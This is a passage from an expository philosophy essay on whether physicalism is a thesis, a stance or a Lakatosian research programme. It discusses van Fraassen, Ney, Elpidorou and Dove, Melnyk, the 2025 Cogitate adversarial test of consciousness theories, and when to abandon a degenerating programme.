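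Ney agrees that this could happen, but says we could still criticise the people who had kept the oath. Others with a different attitude might have reached the truth about minds much sooner, while the physicalists waited for physicists to catch up. She adds that the physicalist and dualist attitudes would still be different, even if they led to the same beliefs. Similarly, a diner who always orders what the chef recommends and one who always orders fish have different policies, even though they eat the same meal when the chef recommends fish.

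Stoljar replies that both points may be true, but neither answers him. We can criticise people for many reasons, and lacking a dualist attitude does not make these people physicalists.

Physicalists' reaction to the neutrino supports Stoljar. Someone who has taken the oath should treat the neutrino's mass and any discovery of basic minds in the same way, as items to add to the list. But no physicalist was troubled by the neutrino, and most would say that discovering basic minds would prove them wrong. This difference is much easier to explain if they hold a thesis that excludes basic minds than if they have only promised to follow physics.

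Van Fraassen could answer that people are bad at predicting what they would give up. The followers of Descartes would not have counted gravity as physical, but later materialists accepted it. If physicists came to posit basic minds, future physicalists might likewise say that such minds had been physical all along. Nobody can rule this out, but physicists have not yet posited any.

### A hypothesis after all

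Spurrett (2017), in *Physicalism as an empirical hypothesis*, argues that van Fraassen's conclusions "run far ahead" of his evidence. Spurrett accepts that scientific revolutions are a good reason not to define the physical by current science alone, but he denies that the only alternative is to accept anything scientists might say. He thinks the changes materialists have accepted so far are all consistent with materialism, properly described, and so do not show that materialists would accept any change whatsoever.

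For example, Rosa's version of physicalism is the belief that nothing basic is mental. Gravity, the electromagnetic field, chance in quantum physics and the neutrino's mass were all surprising, and some of them refuted particular claims that materialists had made about matter. But as far as anyone has found, none of them has thoughts or feelings. A materialist who held Rosa's thesis in 1680 would have had no reason to give it up since. She would only have had to check that physicists' discoveries were not mental, which takes no mysterious ability to recognise the material.

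It may be unfair to credit earlier materialists with a thesis they did not state. Seventeenth-century materialists said, wrongly, that matter was solid and inert, but many of them said so because they wanted to deny that souls and purposes are basic features of the world. That denial has survived every change in physics that van Fraassen describes. As an account of which commitment materialists have kept, the denial of basic minds fits the history at least as well as deference to science does, and it fits better in the case of Democritus, who had no scientists to defer to.

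Van Fraassen's remark about spirits is his best reply. Someone could always add to Newton's law that gravity is really the action of a mind, provided that a mind need not belong to anyone. But the law gives no reason to add this, and a materialist can reject a claim without being able to show that it is inconsistent. His account still fits those materialists, and there are certainly some, who would accept basic minds as soon as physicists did, but his remark does not show that all materialists are like them.

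### Ladyman's combination

Van Fraassen presented the empirical and materialist stances as rivals. In his description, empiricists admire the methods of science and are ready to give up any particular result, while materialists defer to the results. James Ladyman thinks scientists need both. In *The scientistic stance* (2011), he argues that each stance has helped science progress at different times, so someone who wants philosophy to learn from science should combine them.

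Around 1900, the empiricist Ernst Mach refused to believe in atoms because nobody could observe them, while Ludwig Boltzmann rightly went on explaining heat by their motion. Mach also criticised Newton's idea of absolute space because nobody could observe it, but that criticism helped Einstein towards general relativity.

Ladyman (2018), in *Scientism with a Humane Face*, separates the positive and negative parts of each stance. The positive part of materialism includes deference to science and the view that everything is material. The negative part includes the attitudes that nothing is supernatural and that scientists should not postulate special mental or spiritual entities to explain what people do. Ladyman thinks the positive part is in serious trouble because scientists study things like markets and mating strategies, which are not made of matter in any ordinary sense. The negative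 part is easier to defend, and a physicalist can keep it.

This usefully corrects van Fraassen, who said much more about what materialists accept than about what they refuse. It also brings the stance closer to Rosa's belief. A refusal to postulate basic minds is an attitude, but the obvious reason for it is the belief that basic minds probably don't exist.

Egg doubts that the combination is stable. Ladyman and Don Ross wrote in 2007 that they were "both perfect empiricists and perfect materialists" by van Fraassen's criteria, and that nobody could accuse them of self-contradiction, because that charge does not apply to stances. Egg replies that a stance can still be incoherent if its parts give conflicting instructions, and uses the dispute about measurement in quantum mechanics as an example. The question is whether a process exactly like a measurement has one definite result if it takes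 place in an empty laboratory.

If a process has a single result when no one observes it, something unobserved has made the other possibilities disappear, and an empiricist will not want to postulate that. If it does not, either an observer's arrival changes what happens, which a materialist cannot accept, or the world is full of unobserved mixtures of possible results, which an empiricist will dislike even more. An empiricist could refuse to say whether there is a single result, but a materialist who thinks that physics describes everything cannot be content with that.

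Egg's example shows that Ladyman and Ross cannot escape criticism by calling their position a stance. It does not show that nobody can combine the two stances, since most people have values that sometimes conflict, and they manage by deciding which is more important in a given case.

### Can anyone criticise a freely chosen stance?

Van Fraassen accepts that people are free to choose their stances. If stances are also neither true nor false, it may seem that nobody has grounds to criticise anyone else's. He calls his view of knowledge "voluntarism", because he thinks that evidence often leaves rational people a choice about how much to believe. Lipton, in *Epistemic Options*, traces this view partly to the question of how scientific revolutions can be rational. A good Cartesian in 1690 would have counted Newton's force as an occult quality, yet accepting it was not foolish. If reason allows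 more than one policy about what to accept, the change need not have been irrational.

Several philosophers think this allows too much. Baumann (2011), in *Empiricism, stances, and the problem of voluntarism*, warns that it risks permitting irrationality, though he finds some truth in it. Ladyman asked van Fraassen what he would say about someone who defended shooting a person in the head to cure a migraine. Van Fraassen answered that he would call such a person mad, but that his judgment would rely on beliefs about bullets that he shares with nearly everyone else. He reserves "irrational", in its strictest sense, for people who sabotage themselves by their own standards, so a person with bizarre medical beliefs may only be badly mistaken.

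A physicalist stance can fail even that standard, weak as it sounds. Suppose someone takes Ney's oath because she wants true beliefs about what exists, but also thinks that current physics is probably wrong about the most basic things. If the oath requires her to believe that the current list is complete, taking it defeats her purpose. She can fix this by treating the list as provisional. Similarly, the people who keep the oath until the year 3000 may have to admit that it delayed them in learning about minds, which was one of their aims.

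The standard is less useful when two people want different things. Teller points out that we often defend a policy by appealing to a more general one. An employer might defend a rule against discrimination in hiring by appealing to a policy of treating people fairly, and Tomas could defend his search for physical explanations by appealing to one of preferring methods that have worked before. But these appeals have to stop somewhere. Chakravartty (2011), in *A puzzle about voluntarism about rational epistemic stances*, argues that scientists are under pressure to agree on their stances because scientific inquiry favours consensus, whereas philosophers who interpret science are not. The grounds anyone has for choosing a basic stance in philosophy are then a mystery.

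Lipton suggested, more tolerantly, that if empiricists admit their stance is a choice, they cannot simply dismiss other stances. Van Fraassen disagrees. He is tolerant about factual claims, and regards Thales's belief that the Earth was flat as only a mistake. But he holds that to take a stance is to reject its competitors for oneself, and he sees no reason to treat every attitude as equally good. He cites Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher otherwise known for encouraging scientists to explore wild ideas. Feyerabend said that someone is a crank because of how he proceeds after adopting a view, not because of the view itself. A crank keeps defending his original idea and never tests it on the cases that seem to favour his opponents.

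A physicalist can fail this test as easily as a dualist can. Tomas does better by working on pain than he would if he worked only on reflexes and digestion and dismissed every question about why pain hurts, because he would then be avoiding the cases that favour the other side.

Feyerabend also thought that the choice for or against materialism is partly about how to live. In the early 1960s he had defended a very crude materialism, not much different from that of Democritus, against philosophers' objections. In a note added in 1980, he wrote that a materialist language might have more scientific content than everyday language but would lack the associations that connect our talk of the mind with emotions, other people and the arts. He concluded that people have to choose between scientific efficiency and a rich human life, and that this "is a moral choice". Van Fraassen quotes the note with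 approval because Feyerabend treats materialism as something people adopt for the sake of a certain kind of life.

The choice is real if materialists want to replace everyday talk about the mind, as Feyerabend was prepared to do, but most physicalists do not want to. Rosa can believe that grief is a process in the brain and still write a letter of condolence in ordinary words. Even if a world without such words would be a worse place to live, that would not be evidence about what grief is. Moral reasons bear more directly on Tomas's policy, since he has to decide what to do. He has a good reason to continue his research, because it produces better anaesthetics. But if doctors began to trust brain recordings over patients who said they were still in pain, he would have a good reason to object, whatever pain turns out to be.

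## Physicalism as a research programme and working assumption, 2018 to 2026

Tomas can keep looking for the physical causes of pain while one theory of pain after another fails. Some philosophers think physicalism as a whole is like this. They call it a research programme, a term from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who developed the idea around 1970. In their view, physicalism is more than an attitude, but it is not a single thesis that one discovery could refute.

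### Lakatos's scheme

Lakatos wanted to explain why scientists often keep a theory after an observation contradicts it, and why they are often right to. Karl Popper, his senior colleague at the London School of Economics, had taught that a failed prediction refutes a theory. By that standard, astronomers should have given up Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. If it does, the nearest stars should seem to shift against the more distant ones during the year. Copernicus published in 1543, but the shift is so small that nobody detected it until 1838.

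The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes the *hard core* of a research programme as the claims that researchers agree not to give up when a prediction fails. In Newton's programme, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To predict where a planet will be from these laws, astronomers also need assumptions about the masses, positions and speeds of the bodies involved. Lakatos called these auxiliary hypotheses the *protective belt*. A failed prediction shows only that something in the core or the belt is false, and researchers agree to change the belt.

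A programme also includes advice on how to change it. In Newton's programme, the advice for a planet that strays from its predicted path is to look for another body pulling on it. Astronomers did this for Uranus and found Neptune in 1846. They also looked for a body that would explain Mercury's orbit and found none, but Lakatos thought they were right to keep Newton's theory until Einstein's replaced it.

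He did not think every programme deserves such loyalty. A programme is *progressive* if its new versions predict surprising facts and some of those predictions come true, as when Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. It is *degenerating* if its new versions predict nothing new or their predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism. Marxists had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrial country, and when it happened in Russia they added an explanation afterwards. He later accepted that a known fact can count as a success if nobody designed the core to explain it, as when Einstein's theory explained Mercury's orbit.

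For physicalism, the core might be Rosa's belief that everything depends wholly on basic properties that are not mental. The belt would include the current list of those properties, proposals identifying pain with a particular brain process, and explanations of why experience seems non-physical. Kajita and McDonald's discovery that neutrinos have mass did not trouble physicalists because it changed only the belt.

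Lakatos thought that natural science as a whole has no hard core, but *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism* (2012) argues that it has something like one, which includes physicalism, a "metaphysical but nevertheless substantial thesis about the nature of the universe". A hard core is made up of claims, so physicalism is still a thesis when it is treated as a programme, but people protect it and build on it whether or not they are confident that it is true.

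### Past, present and future physics

The philosopher Duško Prelević argues that treating physicalism as a research programme is the best answer to Hempel's dilemma about which physics physicalists mean. A research programme includes a series of theories, some not yet formulated. Physicalists therefore don't have to choose between today's physics and a finished one, just as an eighteenth-century Newtonian didn't have to choose between the astronomy of the day and that of 1846. Gyenis also connects current and future physics, but through a thesis about which differences each will allow people to detect.

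Prelević (2017), in *Hempel's Dilemma and Research Programmes*, adds that current physics is, strictly speaking, inconsistent. An inconsistent description cannot be true, so anyone who believes that the world is exactly as current physics describes it must be wrong. The inconsistency is a less serious problem for physicalism as a research programme. Niels Bohr's early model of the atom was also inconsistent, and Lakatos thought Bohr was right to keep developing it and deal with the inconsistency later.

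Prelević compares his view with the view that physicalism is a stance or attitude, such as Ney's oath to follow physics. He has two main objections to the attitude view:

- It does not explain well why physicalists and their opponents sometimes switch sides.
- It does not explain well why different physicalists do such different things at the same time.

Lakatos's scheme suggests a reason to switch programmes when one is making progress and its rival is not. But people also have reasons to change their policies. Tomas would drop his if it stopped producing better drugs. The scheme also doesn't fit every case. Jackson became a physicalist because he changed his mind about what Mary's new opinion could show, not because neuroscientists had made a surprising prediction.

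The objection about different activities is stronger, at least against the oath. Everyone who takes the oath at the same time receives the same instruction, but a research programme needs a division of labour. One physicalist records from nerve cells, another looks for a definition of "physical", and a third tries to explain why zombies seem possible. The objection is weaker against van Fraassen's account than against Ney's, because van Fraassen said that people who share a stance can still make different decisions.

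Prelević's view also fits the usual histories, which count Democritus as a physicalist. But a programme can connect Democritus with today's physicalists only if they share something, such as the denial that anything basic is mental. Prelević still has to state the programme's core, and Hempel's question arises again if that statement uses the word "physical".

### Explaining things by their parts

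The longest defence of this approach is *Consciousness and Physicalism* (2018), in which Elpidorou and Dove describe physicalism as an interdisciplinary programme that aims to explain natural phenomena *compositionally*, by showing how they result from the workings of their parts. For example, graphite conducts electricity because of the properties and arrangement of its carbon atoms. Elpidorou and Dove say that if the parts are physical, such an explanation shows that the whole is physical too.

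This approach lets them avoid saying whether pain is identical with a brain process or merely supervenes on one. They point out that chemists explain graphite without mentioning either relation. The approach also gives them a reply to the arguments about Mary, zombies and the explanatory gap. They think all these arguments assume that nobody will ever explain experience physically, and they try to show that this assumption has no good support.

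Elpidorou and Dove also try to explain why consciousness would still seem non-physical even if someone explained it. When a person thinks about her pain as a feeling, she typically calls up one kind of experience. When she thinks of it as a brain process, she may call up several, such as a picture of a nerve cell and the sound of a technical term. The thoughts feel so different that she concludes they cannot be about the same thing. They base this proposal on psychological research, so further research could count against it.

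Andrew Melnyk, who defends physicalism as a thesis, liked this proposal but doubted that a programme can do without a thesis. In his review of *Consciousness and Physicalism*, he points out that the programme aims to explain everything open to explanation and thereby show that it is physical. The claim that this can be done is itself a thesis. Elpidorou and Dove need not think it probable, but if they regarded it as a mere guess, they would have no more reason to work on their programme than on a dualist one. They must think that the evidence supports it at least somewhat, and more than it supports any rival.

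The disagreement may therefore be only about how confident to be. Melnyk adds that belief leads to research, since someone with evidence for physicalism has a reason to pursue physical hypotheses first. Aneta Karageorgieva (2025), in the Bulgarian journal *Filosofiya*, similarly calls physicalism a hybrid metaphysical and scientific hypothesis and describes its advantages as a strategy for studying consciousness.

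Melnyk also objects that Elpidorou and Dove say the workings of the parts bring about the whole "given the laws of nature" without specifying which laws. Suppose it is a basic law that a certain pattern of nerve activity produces the experience of red. Chalmers, a dualist, holds much the same view, so an explanation that used this law would not show that the experience is physical. Elpidorou and Dove could restrict the laws to those of physics, but Melnyk argues that the parts could then guarantee the experience only if it were either a physical property or a role that something physical fills, which is the kind of metaphysical claim they wanted to avoid.

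They reject the idea that experience emerges through basic laws of its own, but Melnyk finds no explanation of why their definition excludes it. The omission also matters in practice. If a neuroscientist found a perfectly reliable rule connecting patterns of activity with reported colours, physicalists and dualists would both claim it as a success. Who was right would depend on whether the rule followed from physics, and the study might not provide enough evidence to tell.

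### Broader, deeper and more precise

Ney has moved from her 2008 view of physicalism as an oath towards a position that includes a claim about physics. In her paper describing physicalism as a working assumption behind consciousness research, she rejects what she calls completeness physicalism, the view that some present or future physics accounts for everything. One of her arguments is that nobody has given a good reason to think physics will ever be complete.

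Ney rejects the argument that everything will receive a physical explanation because many things already have. She says this is unlike expecting the next raven to be black, because "everything" is not a kind, as ravens are. She accepts narrower arguments, such as that the remaining large-scale features of living things will probably receive physical explanations because many already have. She thinks past success gives no evidence either way about anything very different from what scientists have already explained. She still recommends starting with physics, because it is the "only well-supported game in town" for a science of the most general matters.

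She proposes *maximality physicalism* instead. It says that the explanations of physics are superior to those of any other science in three respects:

- They are **broader**, because they cover more phenomena.
- They are **deeper**, because they trace what things are made of further down.
- They are **more precise**, because they use more exact mathematics and give results to more decimal places.

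This does not mean that a physical explanation is always best. Putnam asked why a square peg will not go through a narrower round hole in a board. The useful answer is that the peg and the board are both rigid and the peg is too big, whatever they are made of. If that is the *only* correct explanation, physics does not explain everything. This would be a problem for completeness physicalism but not for maximality physicalism, because physicists can still explain why wood is rigid, along with a vast number of other things.

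Ney says the claim that physics is maximal justifies an attitude made up of three dispositions:

- to accept the kinds of things that the best current physical theories say exist, and to use them in one's work
- not to accept the kinds of things that one thinks current physical theories will not explain
- to expect that physical theories in the near future will get better at guiding explanation, prediction and technology

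Unlike the oath, the claim that now supports it can be true or false. If chemists or biologists began to produce broader, deeper and more precise explanations than physicists do, a person with this attitude would lose her reason for it. The expectation that physics will improve is also a belief, and a century without improvement would count against it. Ney's later position is therefore a stance that rests on a belief, which she thinks evidence supports.

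Ney's belief is more modest than Rosa's, however, and may be too modest to support the whole attitude. Chalmers could agree that physics is broader, deeper and more precise than any other science and still be a dualist. Ney needs a further step to get from that claim to refusing to accept anything that physics will not explain. She suggests that it would be unreasonable to believe in phenomena without a physical explanation, but says she is still working on her account of this connection. A dualist will reply that pain is a counterexample, since people have excellent reason to believe in it whether or not physics ever explains it. Ney herself is optimistic that physics will explain it.

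Her position suits Tomas better, though he has never decided what exists by consulting physics. He can say that he starts with physical explanations because they have the best record, and that he does not know whether they will account for everything. He should also consider the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's warning, quoted by Ney, that theories people call fundamental get "an extra dollop of support beyond anything they have earned", and so attract money that might do more good elsewhere. Ney responds by proposing that we assess the practical benefits of existing theories, which nobody can do for a completed physics. For Tomas, that means comparing the benefits of his brain recordings for patients with those of better nursing or psychological treatment.

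### Looking for correlates without choosing a metaphysics

Neuroscientists who study consciousness often look for its *neural correlates*, meaning the brain activity that goes with a particular experience. In a typical experiment, researchers repeatedly show the same picture under conditions in which people notice it only some of the time. The researchers then look for activity that is present only when people report seeing the picture.

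This work can be neutral about metaphysics because its aim is to find which brain activity goes with which experience, not to explain why. A physicalist may think the activity is the experience, an epiphenomenalist that it causes the experience, and a panpsychist that the experience is the activity's inner nature, but all three can accept the same list of correlates. They also share some assumptions, such as that people's reports are a fairly good guide to what they experience.

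Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, make this neutrality explicit. They separate the hard problem from what they call the mapping problem, the task of finding out which kinds of organisation go with which experiences. They exclude only views on which nobody could discover such connections, because those views would make the research impossible, not because they are false. They do assume that experience supervenes on a system's organisation, but even Chalmers's dualism allows this in the actual world.

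Other researchers explicitly adopt a more specific hypothesis. Chandaria and colleagues mention assessments of AI systems by Patrick Butlin and others, who assumed that performing the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness and then asked which systems perform it. Their answer is conditional, so people who reject the assumption can still agree that the answer follows from it.

### The adversarial test of 2025

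One of the largest experiments of this kind compared two leading theories. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when her brain broadcasts information about it through a widespread network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. According to integrated information theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts form an integrated whole, and a number called Φ (phi) measures this integration. The theory's supporters expect to find the relevant whole mainly towards the back of the cortex.

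Supporters of both theories joined with other researchers to form the Cogitate Consortium. They agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count against it, and published their results in *Nature* in 2025. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. Participants watched for particular images but could see all of them clearly. The researchers recorded brain activity using scanners that measure changes in blood flow, sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields, and electrodes already implanted in some epilepsy patients.

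| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | The prefrontal cortex responds when an image appears and again when it disappears. | Researchers generally did not find the response at disappearance. |
| Global workspace | The prefrontal cortex carries information about what the person sees. | It carried information about the type of image, but little about some other features, such as which way a face was turned. |
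| Integrated information | Areas at the back of the cortex stay active for as long as the image is visible. | Some areas did. |
| Integrated information | Areas at the back of the cortex also stay synchronised with one another for that time. | Researchers did not find this lasting synchronisation. |

Each theory therefore failed an important test, but neither failure counts against physicalism. If both theories turned out to be wrong, physicalists would look for another brain process. A complete success would not have refuted dualism either. If the prefrontal cortex had responded exactly as workspace theorists predicted, a dualist could still say that, by a law of nature, broadcasting information produces experience. The researchers tested where and when brain activity accompanies seeing a face, and physicalists and dualists do not disagree about that.

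Supporters of both theories claimed partial vindication. Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, attributes this to the theories' disagreement about what consciousness is rather than what it does. But the failed predictions were about when and where brain activity would occur, not about metaphysics. Lakatos offers a simpler explanation, which is that supporters can keep a theory's hard core and give up other assumptions when predictions fail. Workspace theorists can keep the idea of broadcasting and give up the assumption that the brain must broadcast again when an image disappears. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) applies Lakatos's scheme to integrated information theory, whose hard core consists of the postulates from which its supporters derive Φ. They could keep those postulates and say that the recordings were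 not sensitive enough to detect the synchronisation.

These replies are legitimate if they lead to new predictions. A workspace theorist who says that the brain broadcasts only when an image is important should predict a second response when the disappearance itself matters to the person. If she makes no such prediction, she has saved her theory only by making it predict less.

### Studying access and leaving the feeling aside

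Yang proposes studying *conscious access*, the process by which information becomes available for speech, reasoning and planning. Much of the brain processes quantities that vary smoothly, such as the position of a moving ball, while language and logic use separate symbols, such as words. Yang suggests that conscious access translates between these formats.

If a row of colour patches changes gradually from blue to green, neighbouring patches should produce similar patterns of activity in the smoothly varying system, and distant patches very different ones. If access turns this information into symbols, all the patches a person calls "blue" should instead produce nearly the same pattern. Researchers can look for this loss of gradation in brain recordings. Yang argues that it would distinguish his account from the workspace and integrated information theories, among others.

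He sets the hard problem aside without claiming that it is solved or meaningless. He compares his approach to that of Newton, who calculated the effects of gravity without explaining what produces it, and to that of early geneticists, who studied genes as units of heredity before anyone knew what they were made of. Both comparisons support postponing the deeper question, but they give different reasons for hope. Biologists later discovered what genes are made of by continuing the same kind of research, while Newton's question about gravity was answered only when Einstein changed the theory.

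If Yang's prediction is right, scientists will know more about why people can report some of what happens in their brains and not the rest. That would not be evidence that the feeling of seeing blue is physical, because his account deliberately leaves the feeling out. It would still be a success for Tomas's policy. A drug that stopped patients from reporting pain might work by blocking their access to the pain or by stopping the pain itself, and a good account of access might help Tomas tell which.

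### What would count as degeneration

Whether physicalism is making progress depends on which problem it is meant to solve. In the laboratory's imagined forty years, Rosa and Tomas learned to predict pain ratings almost perfectly. If their successive theories predicted new effects, such as which combinations of drugs would relieve pain, that part of the programme was progressive. The part that was supposed to explain why the activity hurts produced nothing. Success with the ratings does not make up for this, just as good statistics on wages would not have made up for the Marxists' failed predictions.

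The physicalist programme has had some success in predicting experiences. In 2005 Paul Churchland used a standard model of the brain's colour-processing cells to predict what people would see after those cells were fatigued. Someone who stares at a yellow patch and then looks at a black surface should see a blue as dark as black, a colour that no ordinary object has. People who try this often report seeing such a colour. A dualist can explain this by a law that connects the state of those cells with that experience, but the prediction came from research on the brain. By Lakatos's standard, the physicalist programme deserves the credit unless a dualist programme would also have led people to the prediction. The prediction still does not explain why that state of the cells feels like anything.

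The explanatory part of the programme would be degenerating if physicalists kept adding reasons why experience only *seems* hard to explain, and none of those reasons predicted anything new. The proposal that people need special concepts to think about their own experiences is at risk of this. Elpidorou and Dove's version is less at risk because it implies that thinking about brain processes calls up a greater variety of experiences than thinking about feelings does, which psychologists could test. Physicalists would also be falling behind a rival programme if researchers looking for Chalmers's basic laws predicted a new kind of experience that no physical theory had led anyone to expect.

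*Falsification and consciousness* (2020) proposes a stricter test for individual theories. A scientist uses a theory to predict a subject's experience from her brain, then checks the prediction against what the subject says or does. If the brain facts the theory uses can vary independently of these reports, we can imagine replacing her brain with a differently organised system that gives the same reports. The theory would then predict a different experience, even though the evidence for her experience has not changed. The paper argues that some replacement of this kind could falsify any prediction such a programme makes, so the programme must be degenerating.

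This conclusion may be too strong, because a supporter can say that reports from such a strange system are not good evidence of what it experiences. But a supporter who says this rejects the only evidence researchers have about anyone else's experience. Physicalists and dualists face this problem equally, so a theory's failure to solve it favours neither side.

A research programme can be progressive without being true. This was a difficulty for both Popper and Lakatos, because they described how scientists should compare theories and also said that scientists aim at truth. Lakatos thought Popper needed a "whiff of 'inductivism'", a principle that successful theories are more likely to be true or close to it. Rosa needs the same principle to treat the programme's progress as evidence for her belief. Tomas doesn't need it, but he has to expect a programme that has recently made progress to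 make more.

### Programmes without a stopping rule

Lakatos never said when scientists should abandon a degenerating programme. Paul Feyerabend argued that he could not, because telling them to leave as soon as a programme began to degenerate would end programmes that might recover. In 1974, for example, Peter Urbach, working with Lakatos, judged that explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was a degenerating programme. In 1987, James Flynn reported that scores had risen too much between generations for heredity to be the reason, and the environmental programme became the stronger one.

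Feyerabend objected that if Lakatos let scientists stay in a programme as long as they liked, his rules amounted to "anything goes". Lakatos replied that his job was to assess programmes, not to give advice, and that people may stay in a degenerating programme if they admit its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this position, as Feyerabend saw it, to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. The entry's June 2026 revision says the dilemma is still an open problem. *String Theory and General Methodology; a Reciprocal Evaluation* (2009) reaches a similar conclusion about string theory, arguing that by Lakatos's rules people can defend both leaving the programme and staying in it as rational.

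The dilemma is less serious for a field than for one person, because a field can abandon a programme gradually. As the programme's record gets worse, funders can move money and new students can choose other problems, while a few people stay in case it recovers. Tomas can also make a rule for his own laboratory. He might decide to spend ten years looking for a physical explanation of why one pattern of activity hurts and another itches. If by then the work had produced no new prediction about what people feel, he would give half of the project's budget to someone looking for basic laws. He could not prove that ten years is the right number, but choosing it beforehand would stop him from extending the deadline each time it passed.

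A physicalist programme is therefore not a creed merely because nobody can say exactly when to abandon it. It would become one if its members stopped recording failures, or called any discovery physical after it was made. Some physicalists may already do this, but Rosa does not, since she has said that finding basic tastes and smells would prove her wrong. Melnyk also treats his physicalism as refutable, defending it as a hypothesis to be judged by evidence.
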